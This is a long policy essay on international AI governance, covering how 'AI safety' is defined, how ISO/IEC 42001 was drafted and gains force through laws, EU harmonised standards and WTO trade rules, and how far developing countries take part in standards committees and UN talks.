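Protection for domestic companies can be equally hard to identify. In 1989 the European Community banned imports of beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. American and Canadian producers saw the ban as a barrier that helped European farmers. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled that Europe had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment, but they did not find that it was disguised protectionism. European consumers were worried about hormones, and European farmers couldn't use them either. A country that required all medical chatbots to pass a test written by its only domestic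 supplier would raise similar suspicions, even if the test was good.

A common definition might expose some of these abuses, because a government that departed from it would have to explain why. However, the governments that abuse the word would also help to write the definition. The UN General Assembly adopted a convention on cybercrime in December 2024 over the objections of human-rights groups, including Human Rights Watch, which warned that it would spread intrusive surveillance powers across borders. Pakistan's foreign minister has warned of a different abuse, the use of limits on frontier AI as a form of "gatekeeping".

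Narrowing the definition wouldn't remove the problem either, since officials can justify surveillance in the name of security at least as easily as in the name of safety. A more useful protection, at the national or international level, is to make officials state who is harmed, how, and what test would show it. They could easily do this for a rule against chatbots that tell patients to stop taking their tuberculosis drugs, but not for a rule against chatbots that "damage social harmony".

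### When everything counts as safety

A broad definition of "AI safety" could also draw attention away from the worst dangers. India's guidelines link safety with environmental sustainability, and Ramlal wants the term to cover job losses and the emigration of skilled workers. These are serious matters, but if a safety institute divides 20 staff equally among ten subjects, each gets two people, who can't do much to test whether a frontier model could help someone make biological weapons. A minister might also report a rise in spending on AI safety when all the new money had gone to retraining office workers.

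A long list of concerns can still lead to specific policy. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an international appeal, lists engineered pandemics alongside disinformation, mass unemployment and human-rights violations. Its request to governments is still fairly specific, that they agree on a few things AI must never do. An institute could likewise keep a broad definition and reserve some of its staff for the gravest risks.

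People who favour a broad definition have the opposite fear, that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, with three survey experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This suggests that the public can worry about both, but the experiments didn't test whether a government can fund work on both, and the participants lived in two rich countries with many regulators.

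Current harms from AI and the catastrophes that worry frontier researchers compete for attention much more directly in a poor country with few regulators. A narrow definition of AI safety there may leave nobody responsible for a lending program that rejects women or a chatbot that misleads patients, even though those people are being harmed now and the catastrophes may never happen.

A small institute's priorities should also depend on what other institutes are doing. If the British and American institutes have already tested a model for help with biological weapons, a Nigerian test of the same model would add little, because the result would be much the same. But the British institute is unlikely to test the model in Hausa. Nigeria could therefore prevent more harm by concentrating on local failures, provided that the institutes with more money keep testing for shared dangers and tell others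 what they find. At present Nigeria can't count on either. The American centre tests models only if their developers agree, and no treaty obliges it or its British counterpart to share the results.

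## How does an international AI standard come to bind countries that did not write it?

In October 2023 national standards bodies began an eight-week vote on the final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). The cover carried a notice that some drafts become "standards to which reference may be made in national regulations". The resulting standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is voluntary, but a software company in Nairobi may lose a German customer because it has no certificate, and a government that writes different rules for AI may have to defend them at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

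### From proposal to publication

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, wrote ISO/IEC 42001 because a growing number of organisations needed a system for managing AI, according to METI, Japan's economy ministry. The latest edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, the first with a single set of rules for both organisations, sets out the current drafting procedure (ISO/IEC, 2026). ISO/IEC 42001 went through the same main stages under earlier editions.

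| Stage | What happens | What the draft needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start, usually over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of those voting, and experts from at least four or five of the supporters |
| Preparation | Experts write a working draft | Consensus among the experts |
| Committee | Committee members comment for 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus, as judged by the chair |
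| Enquiry | All national bodies may vote, over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies may vote on the final text, over six weeks | The same two thresholds |
| Publication | ISO and IEC correct errors and publish | Nothing further |

The chair can let a project skip the committee stage. A draft that passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication.

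Any national standards body can propose a standard, whether or not it belongs to the committee. Certain outside organisations with a formal link to the committee can also propose standards, but they cannot vote. For SC 42, ISO lists Consumers International, UNESCO and the European Commission among these organisations. In October 2024 the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of LITD 30* listed at least five projects that India had proposed, including a study of whether benchmarks should vary with the context in which people use a system.

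Companies, charities and members of the public comment on draft standards through their national body. In Britain, anyone with a free account could read and comment on the draft of ISO/IEC 42001 until 2 January 2023, according to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*.

Countries outside the committee can help block a draft in the last two votes, because their votes count towards the one-quarter limit on votes against. If all 40 participating members of a committee supported a draft and 14 other countries opposed it, the draft would fail, since 14 out of 54 is just over 25%. But a vote against counts only if it comes with technical comments. A government that thought a draft ignored caste would have to present its objection as a technical problem, such as a missing control or a faulty definition. It would also be objecting late, after the committee had settled most of the text.

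Before those votes, the committee works by consensus, which doesn't require unanimity. The Directives define it as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition" on substantial issues. The committee's leaders decide whether opposition is sustained and comes from an important part of the interests concerned. They have to try to resolve such opposition, but they don't have to succeed. A country that loses the argument can appeal.

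The ballots and the comment period take 38 weeks if every stage runs once at its usual length, but the drafting takes much longer. Work on ISO/IEC 42001 began on 26 August 2020. The standard went out as a draft on 9 November 2022 and was published on 18 December 2023, nearly 40 months after work began. Under the current rules, ISO and IEC cancel a project that hasn't reached the approval stage within 36 months, unless the committee obtains an extension of up to a year.

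OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after the draft of ISO/IEC 42001 went out, so SC 42 had designed the standard before most people had used a chatbot. The committee could still change the text in response to comments. But in October 2024, its amendment to add generative AI to its basic vocabulary was still only a working draft.

### Processes instead of pass marks

ISO/IEC 42001, published as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), covers how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must have an AI policy, put people in charge of it, assess risks, consider how its systems could affect individuals and societies, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. Safety is one of several concerns in the standard, along with security, fairness, transparency and data quality, and the standard sets no limit on how often a chatbot may give dangerous advice.

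The organisation also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. An annex lists controls (measures that change a risk), but the organisation may leave some out if it records its reasons.

Two hypothetical companies sell medical chatbots in northern Nigeria. One decides that no more than 1% of its answers in Hausa may be harmful, and tests for that. The other tests only in English. Both could have a policy, a risk assessment and orderly records. A good auditor would ask the second company why it had ignored the language its patients speak, because the standard requires companies to consider where and how people will use the system. But no clause requires the auditor to fail a company for not testing in Hausa.

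This leaves much room for local definitions of AI safety. The standard lists local law, culture, traditions and values among the things an organisation may need to take into account. However, each company decides how to do this, and may not do it as the government would like. A government can change that by passing a law, because companies that follow ISO/IEC 42001 must commit to meeting the requirements that apply to them. If Nigeria made a Hausa test compulsory, for example, a certified company would have to plan for it.

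Other standards may leave countries less room to define safety for themselves. SC 42 has projects on testing AI systems, on measuring their performance and on functional safety, and a standard that specifies a test method can determine which failures a tester will find. Nigeria could comply fully with ISO/IEC 42001 and keep its own view of what harms patients, but that might be harder under a standard that set the test questions, the languages and the passing score.

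### How a voluntary text becomes hard to avoid

National bodies often adopt international standards as their own. In July 2024, India adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as an identical national standard, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024). Adoption alone does not bind companies, because national standards are also voluntary, but it gives ministries a convenient text to cite.

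A law can make a standard compulsory, or the easiest way to comply, by citing it. Colorado's AI law of 2024, as first passed, required companies that used high-risk systems to have a reasonable risk-management programme, and named ISO/IEC 42001 as one of the frameworks for judging what was reasonable. Legislators later postponed the law, but laws in other fields commonly cite standards in this way. If a law cites whichever edition of a standard is current, rather than a fixed edition, a vote in SC 42 can change companies' duties in a country without a new vote in its parliament, even if its standards body opposed the change.

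Customers can have the same effect without any law. A bank in Frankfurt might require a certificate from all its software suppliers, including one in Bengaluru, and a health ministry might require one when it buys a chatbot. DQS's *ISO 42001 Explained* reports that customers increasingly ask suppliers to document how they govern AI. DQS gives no figures, and it has an interest in making this claim because it sells certification.

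Independent auditors, not ISO, issue the certificates, and they certify the company's management system rather than the chatbot. A buyer therefore cannot treat the certificate as proof that the chatbot works in Hausa. Smaller suppliers may also struggle with the paperwork. In April 2024 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) approved a proposal for a handbook to help small and medium-sized firms use the standard, and began preliminary work on guidelines for auditors.

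Large suppliers can carry a standard into countries that have never considered it. Once a developer has organised its tests and records around the demands of its biggest customers, it has little reason to change them for Malawi. Malawians may benefit from the extra care, but they will get the safeguards that those customers asked for.

### The EU's harmonised standards

The EU's method is more formal. Its AI Act leaves much of the technical detail of the rules for high-risk systems to European standards. When the European Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a developer that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", so regulators treat the system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless somebody shows otherwise. A developer can take another approach but must then show that it is good enough. For certain biometric systems, a developer that doesn't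 apply the harmonised standards must also have an outside body check its work.

EU law is the clearest route by which a standard comes to bind people whose country didn't write it. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about toys, that harmonised standards form part of that law. A Kenyan company that sells a hiring program to a German employer must comply with the AI Act, and the cheapest way to do so will probably be to follow a standard from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations. Kenya's standards body has no vote in either organisation.

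The European standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The one on quality management, which is closest in subject to ISO/IEC 42001, reached public enquiry only in October 2025. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, partly because the standards were not ready.

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management, is now also a European standard. CEN approved it without changes on 13 March 2026. According to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the standards bodies of 34 countries had to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards by September 2026. The list includes three middle-income countries outside the EU: Serbia, North Macedonia and Türkiye.

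CEN's approval of ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't give companies a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission would also have to cite the standard in the Official Journal for the purposes of the Act. The standard is a poor fit because the Act covers risks to people, while ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company build its risk criteria around its own objectives. The European committee has therefore been writing a separate standard on quality management.

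### What trade law asks of governments

For governments outside Europe, the most general source of pressure is the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, or TBT Agreement. It applies to technical regulations, which are mandatory rules about a product's characteristics or how producers make it. Governments must not treat imports worse than similar domestic products (Article 2.1), and their regulations must not restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate objective, such as protecting human health or safety (Article 2.2).

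Article 2.4 gives international standards their force. If a government needs a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, the government must use the standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for the regulation. It is exempt if the standard would be "an ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving its objective. The article lists climate, geography and fundamental technological problems as reasons, but the words "for instance" show that there can be others.

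Peru won the leading case on this article. The European Community allowed only one species of fish, common in European waters, to be sold as "sardines". An international food standard let sellers use the name for other species if they added, for example, the country of origin. In 2002 the WTO's appeal judges ruled that Europe had not used the standard as a basis for its regulation, because the two contradicted each other. They also ruled that the complaining country must prove that the standard would be effective and appropriate, which Peru did. The case shows that a developing economy can use an international standard against a richer one, but also that a government which departs from a standard is not presumed to have broken the rules.

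Under the WTO agreement, a standard counts as international only if it comes from a body whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. ISO and IEC try to meet the WTO's principles on openness and consensus. A test method from the ten-member network of AI safety institutes probably wouldn't qualify if the network chose its own members, however good the method was.

Article 2.5 gives governments a further reason to follow international standards. If a regulation pursues one of the objectives named in Article 2.2 and follows the relevant international standard, WTO judges presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a complaining government can try to rebut this. A regulation that departs from the standard gets no such protection, but it isn't presumed illegal either. The difference may be enough to persuade a ministry with one trade lawyer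 that it is wise to copy the standard.

Developing members have some extra latitude. Under Article 12.4 they "should not be expected to use international standards", including test methods, that don't suit their development, financial and trade needs. The preceding sentence is about measures that preserve local technology and production methods, so a country that relied on Article 12.4 for another purpose would face objections. Article 12.8 lets the WTO's TBT committee exempt a developing member from its obligations, but only on request and for a limited time. Article 12.3 requires all members to take account of developing members' needs when they regulate. Indonesia invoked it against an American ban on clove cigarettes and lost on that point, although it won the case on discrimination. Article 12 is therefore useful mainly as additional support for a regulation that can be defended on other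 grounds.

### Is a chatbot a product?

The TBT Agreement covers goods and expressly excludes services. A medical device that contains a language model is a good. A chatbot that a clinic uses through a website for a monthly fee looks much more like a service. A model that the clinic downloads is harder to classify, because it is delivered electronically but runs on the clinic's own computer.

WTO members have not settled the question. IISD's *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence* notes that they were still negotiating over electronic commerce 25 years into a programme meant to settle it. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, finds that WTO discussions have focused mainly on e-commerce. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, argues that classifying all generative AI as goods is untenable.

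If an AI system is a service, the WTO's services agreement applies instead. Its rules on technical standards are looser, and many of its obligations apply only in sectors that a government has agreed to open. Soprana's thesis on AI and that agreement finds some uncertainty about how rules from the early 1990s apply to AI. A government that regulates chatbots therefore can't safely assume either that the TBT Agreement binds it or that it doesn't. Locks (2023), a set of slides on AI and trade rules, includes medical software among the digital areas that governments regulate.

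### A language test for clinic chatbots

Suppose Nigeria requires every chatbot that advises patients in its clinics to pass a test. The chatbot must answer 500 medical questions in each of Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. At least 95% of its answers must agree with the national treatment guidelines, and none may be dangerous. No international standard requires this test. An American developer's chatbot fails it, and the developer asks its government to complain.

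Nigeria's lawyers would first ask whether the test is a regulation or a condition of purchase. If the health ministry applies it only to chatbots it buys for public clinics, the TBT Agreement doesn't apply, because Article 1.4 leaves government purchasing to a separate agreement, which Nigeria has not joined. The ministry could write the test into its contracts with little risk under either agreement. The rest of the analysis matters only if the test also applies to private clinics.

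Which WTO agreement applies may depend on whether the chatbot counts as a good or a service. The rule could fall under the TBT Agreement when a clinic buys a device with a small model installed, and under the services agreement when it subscribes to a frontier model online, though patients would see little difference. Since the ministry can't know how WTO judges would classify each chatbot, it would be sensible to write a rule that satisfies the TBT Agreement either way.

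Assuming that the agreement applies, the test is part of a technical regulation, because it is mandatory and concerns what the product does. The United States could argue that ISO/IEC 42001 is the relevant international standard and that Nigeria should ask for a certificate instead. Nigeria could reply that the standard may not be relevant to this regulation, because it covers how a company manages AI rather than how a chatbot must perform. It could also reply that, even if the standard is relevant, it would be ineffective on its own, since a company could hold a certificate without ever having tested its chatbot in Hausa. Alternatively, Nigeria could accept the certificate as evidence of good management and still require the language test without contradicting the standard.

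Nigeria would probably win on Article 2.4, but it would not have the presumption in Article 2.5, so it would have to be ready to defend the test under Article 2.2. Protecting patients is plainly a legitimate objective, and the small models' poor medical advice in Hausa is good evidence of a real danger. It would be harder to show that nothing less restrictive would work as well. A warning label wouldn't help a patient who can't tell that a fluent answer is wrong. But a clinic in Kano whose patients all speak Hausa doesn't need a chatbot that has passed in Igbo. Nigeria could fix this by requiring a pass only in the languages for which a clinic uses the chatbot.

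Nigeria also needs a reason for the 95% figure. If Nigerian nurses gave the right answer 85% of the time, the American side would ask why a machine had to do so much better. Nigeria could answer that nurses can examine the patient and call a doctor. The agreement lets governments choose their own level of protection, but officials should decide on their explanation before publishing the figure.

How Nigeria runs the test matters as much as the rule. Nigerian developers must take it on the same terms as foreign ones, and a Nigerian company that sells chatbots shouldn't write the questions. Under Article 5, fees for foreign and domestic products must be equitable, and the tests must be no stricter than Nigeria needs to be confident in the result. When a supplier changes its product, the new test may cover only what is necessary to restore that confidence. This limit could be awkward to apply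 to AI, because developers update their models often and a small change can affect answers in unexpected places. A ministry might reasonably repeat 50 of the questions after a minor update and all of them when the supplier switches to a new model. Article 6 also encourages governments to accept equivalent tests from abroad, so a laboratory in Niger with qualified Hausa speakers should have a chance to run the test.

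Because no international standard covers the test and the test could significantly affect trade, Nigeria must notify other WTO members while it can still change the draft. It must give them time to comment and must consider their comments. It must then leave a reasonable interval before the rule takes effect, unless the danger to patients is urgent.

Nigeria would hardly need Article 12. The government could cite its development needs under it if the judges decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was both relevant and adequate. But the health argument is better, because a test in Nigerian languages does not obviously preserve local production methods.

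The case might never get that far. Only governments can bring disputes, and the WTO's appeal court has lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can often stall by appealing. Most complaints about technical regulations stay in the TBT committee, where diplomats ask for explanations and sometimes obtain changes. *Committee reviews work on transparency, discusses AI, semiconductors, metrology in trade* (WTO, 2025) reports that the committee was preparing discussions on emerging technologies. The bigger risk for Nigeria is that a developer that dislikes the test will stop selling to Nigerian clinics.

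Nigeria's legal position could also change after the rule is in force. In October 2024 the Bureau of Indian Standards listed a working draft of an international standard on evaluating the accuracy of systems that process human language. If SC 42 completed such a standard and it covered medical chatbots, Article 2.4 would require Nigeria to use it as a basis for its rule or explain why it would not work. The judges in the sardines case held that this duty applies to existing regulations. A standard that specified testing in the languages patients speak would support Nigeria's test, but one that accepted results in English alone would put the test in doubt. Nigeria's best chance to prevent that would be to object while SC 42 was still writing the standard.

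## Do international AI standards reflect a narrow set of countries?

Nigeria's language test for clinic chatbots could one day depend on a standard from SC 42, so it matters who writes those standards. Critics often say that a narrow set of rich countries does. This is still a fair description of the people who lead the work and, as far as anyone can tell, of those who do most of the drafting, but the committee's membership has widened a great deal and no longer fits it. Nobody has shown whether the content of the standards also reflects a narrow set of countries.

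### Who belongs

According to ISO, SC 42 had 31 participating members and 16 observing members in December 2020. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports 49 participating and 26 observing members as of September 2025. These 75 national bodies are about 43% of ISO's 175 members.

The plan puts the share from developing countries at more than a third, but doesn't name them or explain which countries count as developing. Around 2024, when SC 42 had about 40 participating members, roughly half were European and 13 were low- or middle-income countries. Those 13 included China, India and Malaysia, but also Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with Ecuador the only one from Latin America. A third is a low share for developing economies, which make up well over half of the world's countries and more than four-fifths of its people, although each member's vote counts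 equally.

Many diplomatic initiatives on AI have been less open. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven non-UN initiatives, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley declaration. Seven countries were party to all of them and 118 were party to none. Uganda and Zimbabwe were among the 118, yet both have had a vote in SC 42. None of the seven initiatives was a technical standard, so the count doesn't show who writes standards.

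Recounting the same seven texts would probably change little, because several are finished statements by groups with fixed membership, such as the G7. But the UN has since created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all its members.

### Who leads

The American National Standards Institute runs SC 42's secretariat, and the chair, Wael Diab, comes from the American delegation too. He has led the committee since it began, and ISO gives his term as lasting until the end of 2027. Smaller groups do the detailed work under leaders called convenors. ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed 13 convenors in November 2024:

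| Subject of the group | Convenors' national bodies |
|---|---|
| Foundations, such as vocabulary and management | Canada |
| Data | United States |
| Trustworthiness | Ireland |
| Uses of AI | Japan |
| Computing methods | China |
| Testing | United Kingdom (two convenors) |
| Health | Japan |
| Functional safety | Italy |
| Human language | France, South Africa |
| Certification schemes | Switzerland, Australia |

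Of the countries holding these posts, only China and South Africa are developing economies. South Africa's post in the human language group is important for other African countries because the group is working on how to evaluate systems that process language. In September 2025 the group planned to have drafts ready for a ballot within a year.

Convenors have no extra votes and are supposed to be neutral. But they run the meetings and judge when a group has reached consensus, so countries that never lead a group have less influence over which objections delay a draft.

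The same countries lead much of ISO and IEC's work on other subjects. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) compiled more than two decades of data from annual reports and archived web pages. In 2023, OECD members, most of them rich, held 84% of ISO's leadership posts. Non-OECD countries other than China held 4.5%, up from 1% in 1998, but their share had barely changed for a decade. At IEC, OECD members held more than 90% of committee secretariats, and the share held by non-OECD countries other than China had fallen from 2% to 1%.

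China is the main exception. It held 21 leadership posts at ISO in 1998 and 373 in 2023, which put it third in the world. Its rise at IEC was smaller, from 6 secretariats in 2012 to 15 in 2024, when Germany had 38. China participated in 465 ISO committees in 2005 and 763 in 2024, more than any of the big Western countries.

Some Western observers fear that the Chinese government is using these posts to spread its values. It has subsidised companies according to how many experts they send or proposals they make. However, the United States Studies Centre found that China held fewer posts than its patents and scientific papers would predict, while European countries tended to hold more. Patents are an imperfect measure, since Chinese subsidies may have inflated their number. The centre also cites a study ordered by the US Congress in 2021, in which the American companies surveyed considered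 ISO and IEC robust and saw little increase in China's effective influence. These companies had good reason to complain about a Chinese takeover, so their lack of alarm is fairly good evidence that there hadn't been one.

India holds few leadership posts in standards bodies relative to its research output. Only China and the United States produced more scientific and engineering papers, but in 2024 India ranked 15th for leadership of ISO committees, with 24 posts, and led no IEC committee. It ranked 11th for participation in ISO committees. The Indian government had made leadership in standards bodies an official aim in 2018. China's posts also lagged behind its research until about 2009, so India may yet catch up.

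### Who turns up and who drafts

A country can be a member without sending anyone to meetings. Attendance lists from the plenary meetings of JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, give some idea of how often this happens. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) recorded 29 participating members at the May 2025 meeting in Singapore, ten of them developing economies. A year later, in São Paulo, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) recorded 25, and only five were developing economies: Brazil, China, India, Nigeria and South Africa. The number of rich countries rose from 19 to 20. The number of observer countries fell from six, including Ethiopia and Rwanda, to one, Peru.

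ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2025) counts 47 national bodies in the committee's work, so little more than half that number took part in São Paulo. Distance may have kept some countries away, but it can't explain the absence of Ecuador, which went to Singapore but not to a meeting on its own continent. The lists suggest that rich countries attend more consistently, though two meetings can't establish a trend.

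The public figures for SC 42 are only totals, which ISO/IEC JTC 1 doesn't break down by country. The committee has more than 800 experts, and about 250 people attend each plenary, half of them online. If the experts were spread evenly, each participating member would have about 16.

Editors, who turn a group's decisions into text, are easier to trace. In October 2020 SC 42 reappointed the editors of 11 projects, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. Four of these posts went to British experts, two to French experts, two to German experts, and one each to experts from Japan, China and India. The Indian editor was in charge of a standard on managing the analysis of big data. The sample is small and rather old, but it shows a similar pattern to the list of convenors.

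Because so little information is public, Roberts and Ziosi held 50 interviews with insiders about how well standards bodies could deal with bias in language models. They spoke to people who write standards, people in rival organisations, and people in government and business who use the standards. They wanted this range of views partly because people who write standards have an interest in praising their own institutions. The interviews were a sensible way to find out what kinds of problem exist, but they can't show how common each problem is, since the interviewees were not a random sample.

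Interviewees agreed that SC 42 had broad national membership, and one called AI the most diverse standards work they had taken part in. But they said civil society, small and medium-sized companies, and people from what they called the Global South were missing or weakly represented. Rich countries sent far larger delegations and spoke more. Members from developing economies often abstained from votes because they had taken less part in the discussions beforehand.

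Several interviewees also said that some big technology companies had great influence. One contrasted well-paid company staff who spent "80 hours a week" on standards with civil-society experts who struggled to find five. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) turns this remark into a general statement that Big Tech staff attend for up to 80 hours a week, citing Roberts and Ziosi, but nobody measured these hours. Eighty hours a week is more than 11 hours a day without a day off, so the interviewee was probably exaggerating. A large gap between full-time professionals and volunteers is easy to believe, but there is no good figure for its size.

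### What it costs to take part

Time is probably the largest burden of taking part. SC 42 had 61 active projects in September 2025. An expert with five hours a week to follow them all could give each about five minutes a week. A small country therefore has to choose one or two projects and leave the rest to others. Newcomers also take a long time to become useful. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a person needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process.

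Travel adds to the cost of taking part. If a trip cost $4,000, a standards body that sent two experts to two plenaries a year would spend $16,000 on travel alone. Nine of SC 42's first 15 plenaries had a physical venue. Two of these were in developing economies, in Beijing and Delhi, and none was in Africa or Latin America. Experts can now join online, but a meeting that starts at 9 a.m. in Seoul starts at 3 a.m. in Kampala. Those who join remotely also miss the informal conversations in which delegates work out compromises.

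Language is another barrier. The official languages of ISO and IEC are English, French and Russian. An engineer from Brazil or Egypt has to argue over the exact wording of a definition in a second or third language, against people who may have grown up speaking it.

In *Levelling the Standardization Playing Field in a Globalized Digital Economy*, Srivastava and Mainwaring (2022) draw on their combined 60 years of work in standards bodies to describe further obstacles. Poorer countries often find it hard to manage full membership of ISO and IEC, the only kind that comes with a vote. ISO's "correspondent" members may observe meetings, and its "subscriber" members may only follow the work from outside. Some countries attend for years without proposing anything. They may comment on other people's drafts, but by then companies and governments from industrialised countries have often agreed on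 a common strategy.

Srivastava and Mainwaring also found that surprisingly few delegates had read the rules of procedure. Those who had read them could object when a group broke a rule, or speed up a project by making sure it met every requirement. This barrier is cheaper to remove than most, since training two people in the rules costs a standards body much less than matching Germany's delegation.

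ISO sells its standards. ISO/IEC 42001 costs roughly 200 Swiss francs, and some national editions cost more. Committee members see the drafts for free, so the price mainly affects people outside the committee, such as a small company in Nairobi or a patients' group that wants to know what a certificate means. SC 42 did support a request in April 2023 to make its AI vocabulary standard free.

Grants could pay for more experts from developing economies, but Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees knew of few such grants. The AI Standards Hub in Britain and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have instead collected comments from people outside the committees and passed them on. Some civil-society interviewees doubted that this would give them real influence. Wider participation can also slow the work. Experts who could attend only some meetings reopened questions on which the group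 had nearly agreed. Funding regular attendance would ease that problem, but inviting more people to occasional meetings could make it worse.

### Does the text favour the countries that wrote it?

No published study seems to trace the wording of an AI standard back to the people or countries behind it. ISO and IEC don't publish how each country voted or what it proposed, but their committees record which national body made each comment on a draft and how the committee decided to handle it. A researcher with access to those records could compare how often SC 42 accepts comments from Uganda and from Germany. The comparison would miss whatever experts settled in conversation, but it would be far better than guessing each country's influence from a list of members.

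The closest evidence concerns subjects on which countries' values differ. Many of the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed doubted that standards bodies could deal with fairness at all, because delegates have to put their disagreements in technical terms. One said that standards had traditionally dealt with things people could measure, whereas fairness depends on the circumstances. Others were more hopeful, as long as the standards gave general technical guidance and didn't prescribe an ethical position.

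A 2021 ISO/IEC report on bias treats it as a special kind of inaccuracy and doesn't deal directly with the moral question of fairness. Suppose a lending program in India correctly predicts that people from a certain caste repay less often, because employers discriminate against them and pay them badly. Many people would think it unfair to refuse them loans for this reason, even though the prediction is accurate. The report gives an Indian regulator little help with this problem because it concentrates on accuracy. However, this limitation may have more to do with the habits of engineers than with their nationality.

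Rich countries don't always agree with each other on such questions either. Under a common American rule of thumb, an employer may be discriminating if it selects people from one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If it hires 50% of the men who apply, for example, it should hire at least 40% of the women. One interviewee said using a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain.

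Developing economies can influence what SC 42 works on. In April 2023, for example, it approved India's proposal to study benchmarks that vary with context, an idea close to what supporters of local definitions of AI safety want. But this is one project among dozens, and a study doesn't set requirements.

### Countries or companies?

National delegations don't always represent national interests, because their experts often work for companies. A multinational can pay its staff in several countries to join their national committees, and some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that big technology companies were doing this to influence those countries' votes. The country an expert represents can therefore be a poor guide to whose interests that expert knows best. Diab, the American chair of SC 42, worked for the Chinese company Huawei when the committee first met in 2018. In 2025 the chair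 of JTC 1 worked for Intel. Chairs are supposed to set aside their employers' and countries' interests, and nothing suggests that these two did otherwise.

The most influential companies aren't necessarily those that build frontier models. Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other developers were largely absent from SC 42. Makers of internet equipment need common standards for their products to work together, but chatbots work without them, so frontier developers have less reason to attend. The committee may lack expertise on the most dangerous models, as well as on the needs of poor countries.

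ISO lists 29 outside organisations that can take part in SC 42's work without a vote. They include MLCommons, an industry group that writes AI benchmarks. At least ten are European bodies, including the European Parliament and a federation of trade unions. The list includes no regional body for Africa (such as the African Union), Asia or Latin America.

Developing economies have enough votes in SC 42 to stop a standard if they vote together. If they hold a third of the 49 participating seats, they have at least 16 votes. If only participating members voted, 13 votes against would exceed the one-quarter limit on negative votes. But abstentions don't count, so if 11 of the 16 abstained and five voted against, the draft would pass by 33 votes to five. Countries also can't add a requirement to a draft by blocking it. If African countries want a standard to require tests in the languages that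 patients speak, someone has to propose the clause, defend it in meetings and keep attending until the group accepts it.

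## Where do developing economies take part in talks on AI governance, and what have they obtained?

Members of SC 42 can vote down a draft, but most talks on AI governance end without a vote, so it is harder to tell what a country gains by taking part. A government has presence if its delegates attend, a voice if they can speak or help choose the subject before others have settled the matter, and influence if the result would have been different without them. Since the Bletchley summit, developing economies have gained a great deal of presence and, at the UN, a fair amount of voice, but clear cases of influence are few and mostly small.

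| Forum | Who may attend | Who sets the agenda | Who writes the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members, plus companies, researchers and civil society | Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country | The co-chairs, in their own name |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, who do not represent governments | The panel, within its mandate | The panel |
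| AI summits | Whomever the host invites | The host | The host, in talks with the governments it wants to sign |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten members | The members | The members |
| G7 | Seven rich countries, the EU and invited guests | The country in the chair | The G7 members |
| African Union, ASEAN | Their member states | The member states | The member states |

### The UN's Global Dialogue

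The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits the Dialogue to non-military AI and to one meeting a year of up to two days. The resolution lists seven subjects, including safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in countries' capacity, human rights and the compatibility of different national approaches. For each meeting, the Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write a summary. Because governments don't negotiate the summary, they can't block it and aren't bound by it.

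The first co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, grouped the seven subjects into four themes:

- the opportunities and wider implications of AI;
- bridging divides between countries, through skills, access and infrastructure;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, together with the compatibility of national approaches;
- human rights, transparency and human oversight.

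A government and a representative of another group jointly led the discussion of each theme. Rebecca Finlay, who helped lead the one on safe AI, says in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that a roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists.

According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 3,000 people attended the meeting in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. They included delegations from 163 countries, six heads of state or government, more than 60 ministers and people from over 1,000 other organisations. Three foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry helped bring participants from developing countries.

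With so many people there, few could say much. Three minutes for each of the 163 delegations would have taken more than eight hours, and three minutes for each of the other organisations would have taken another 50 hours.

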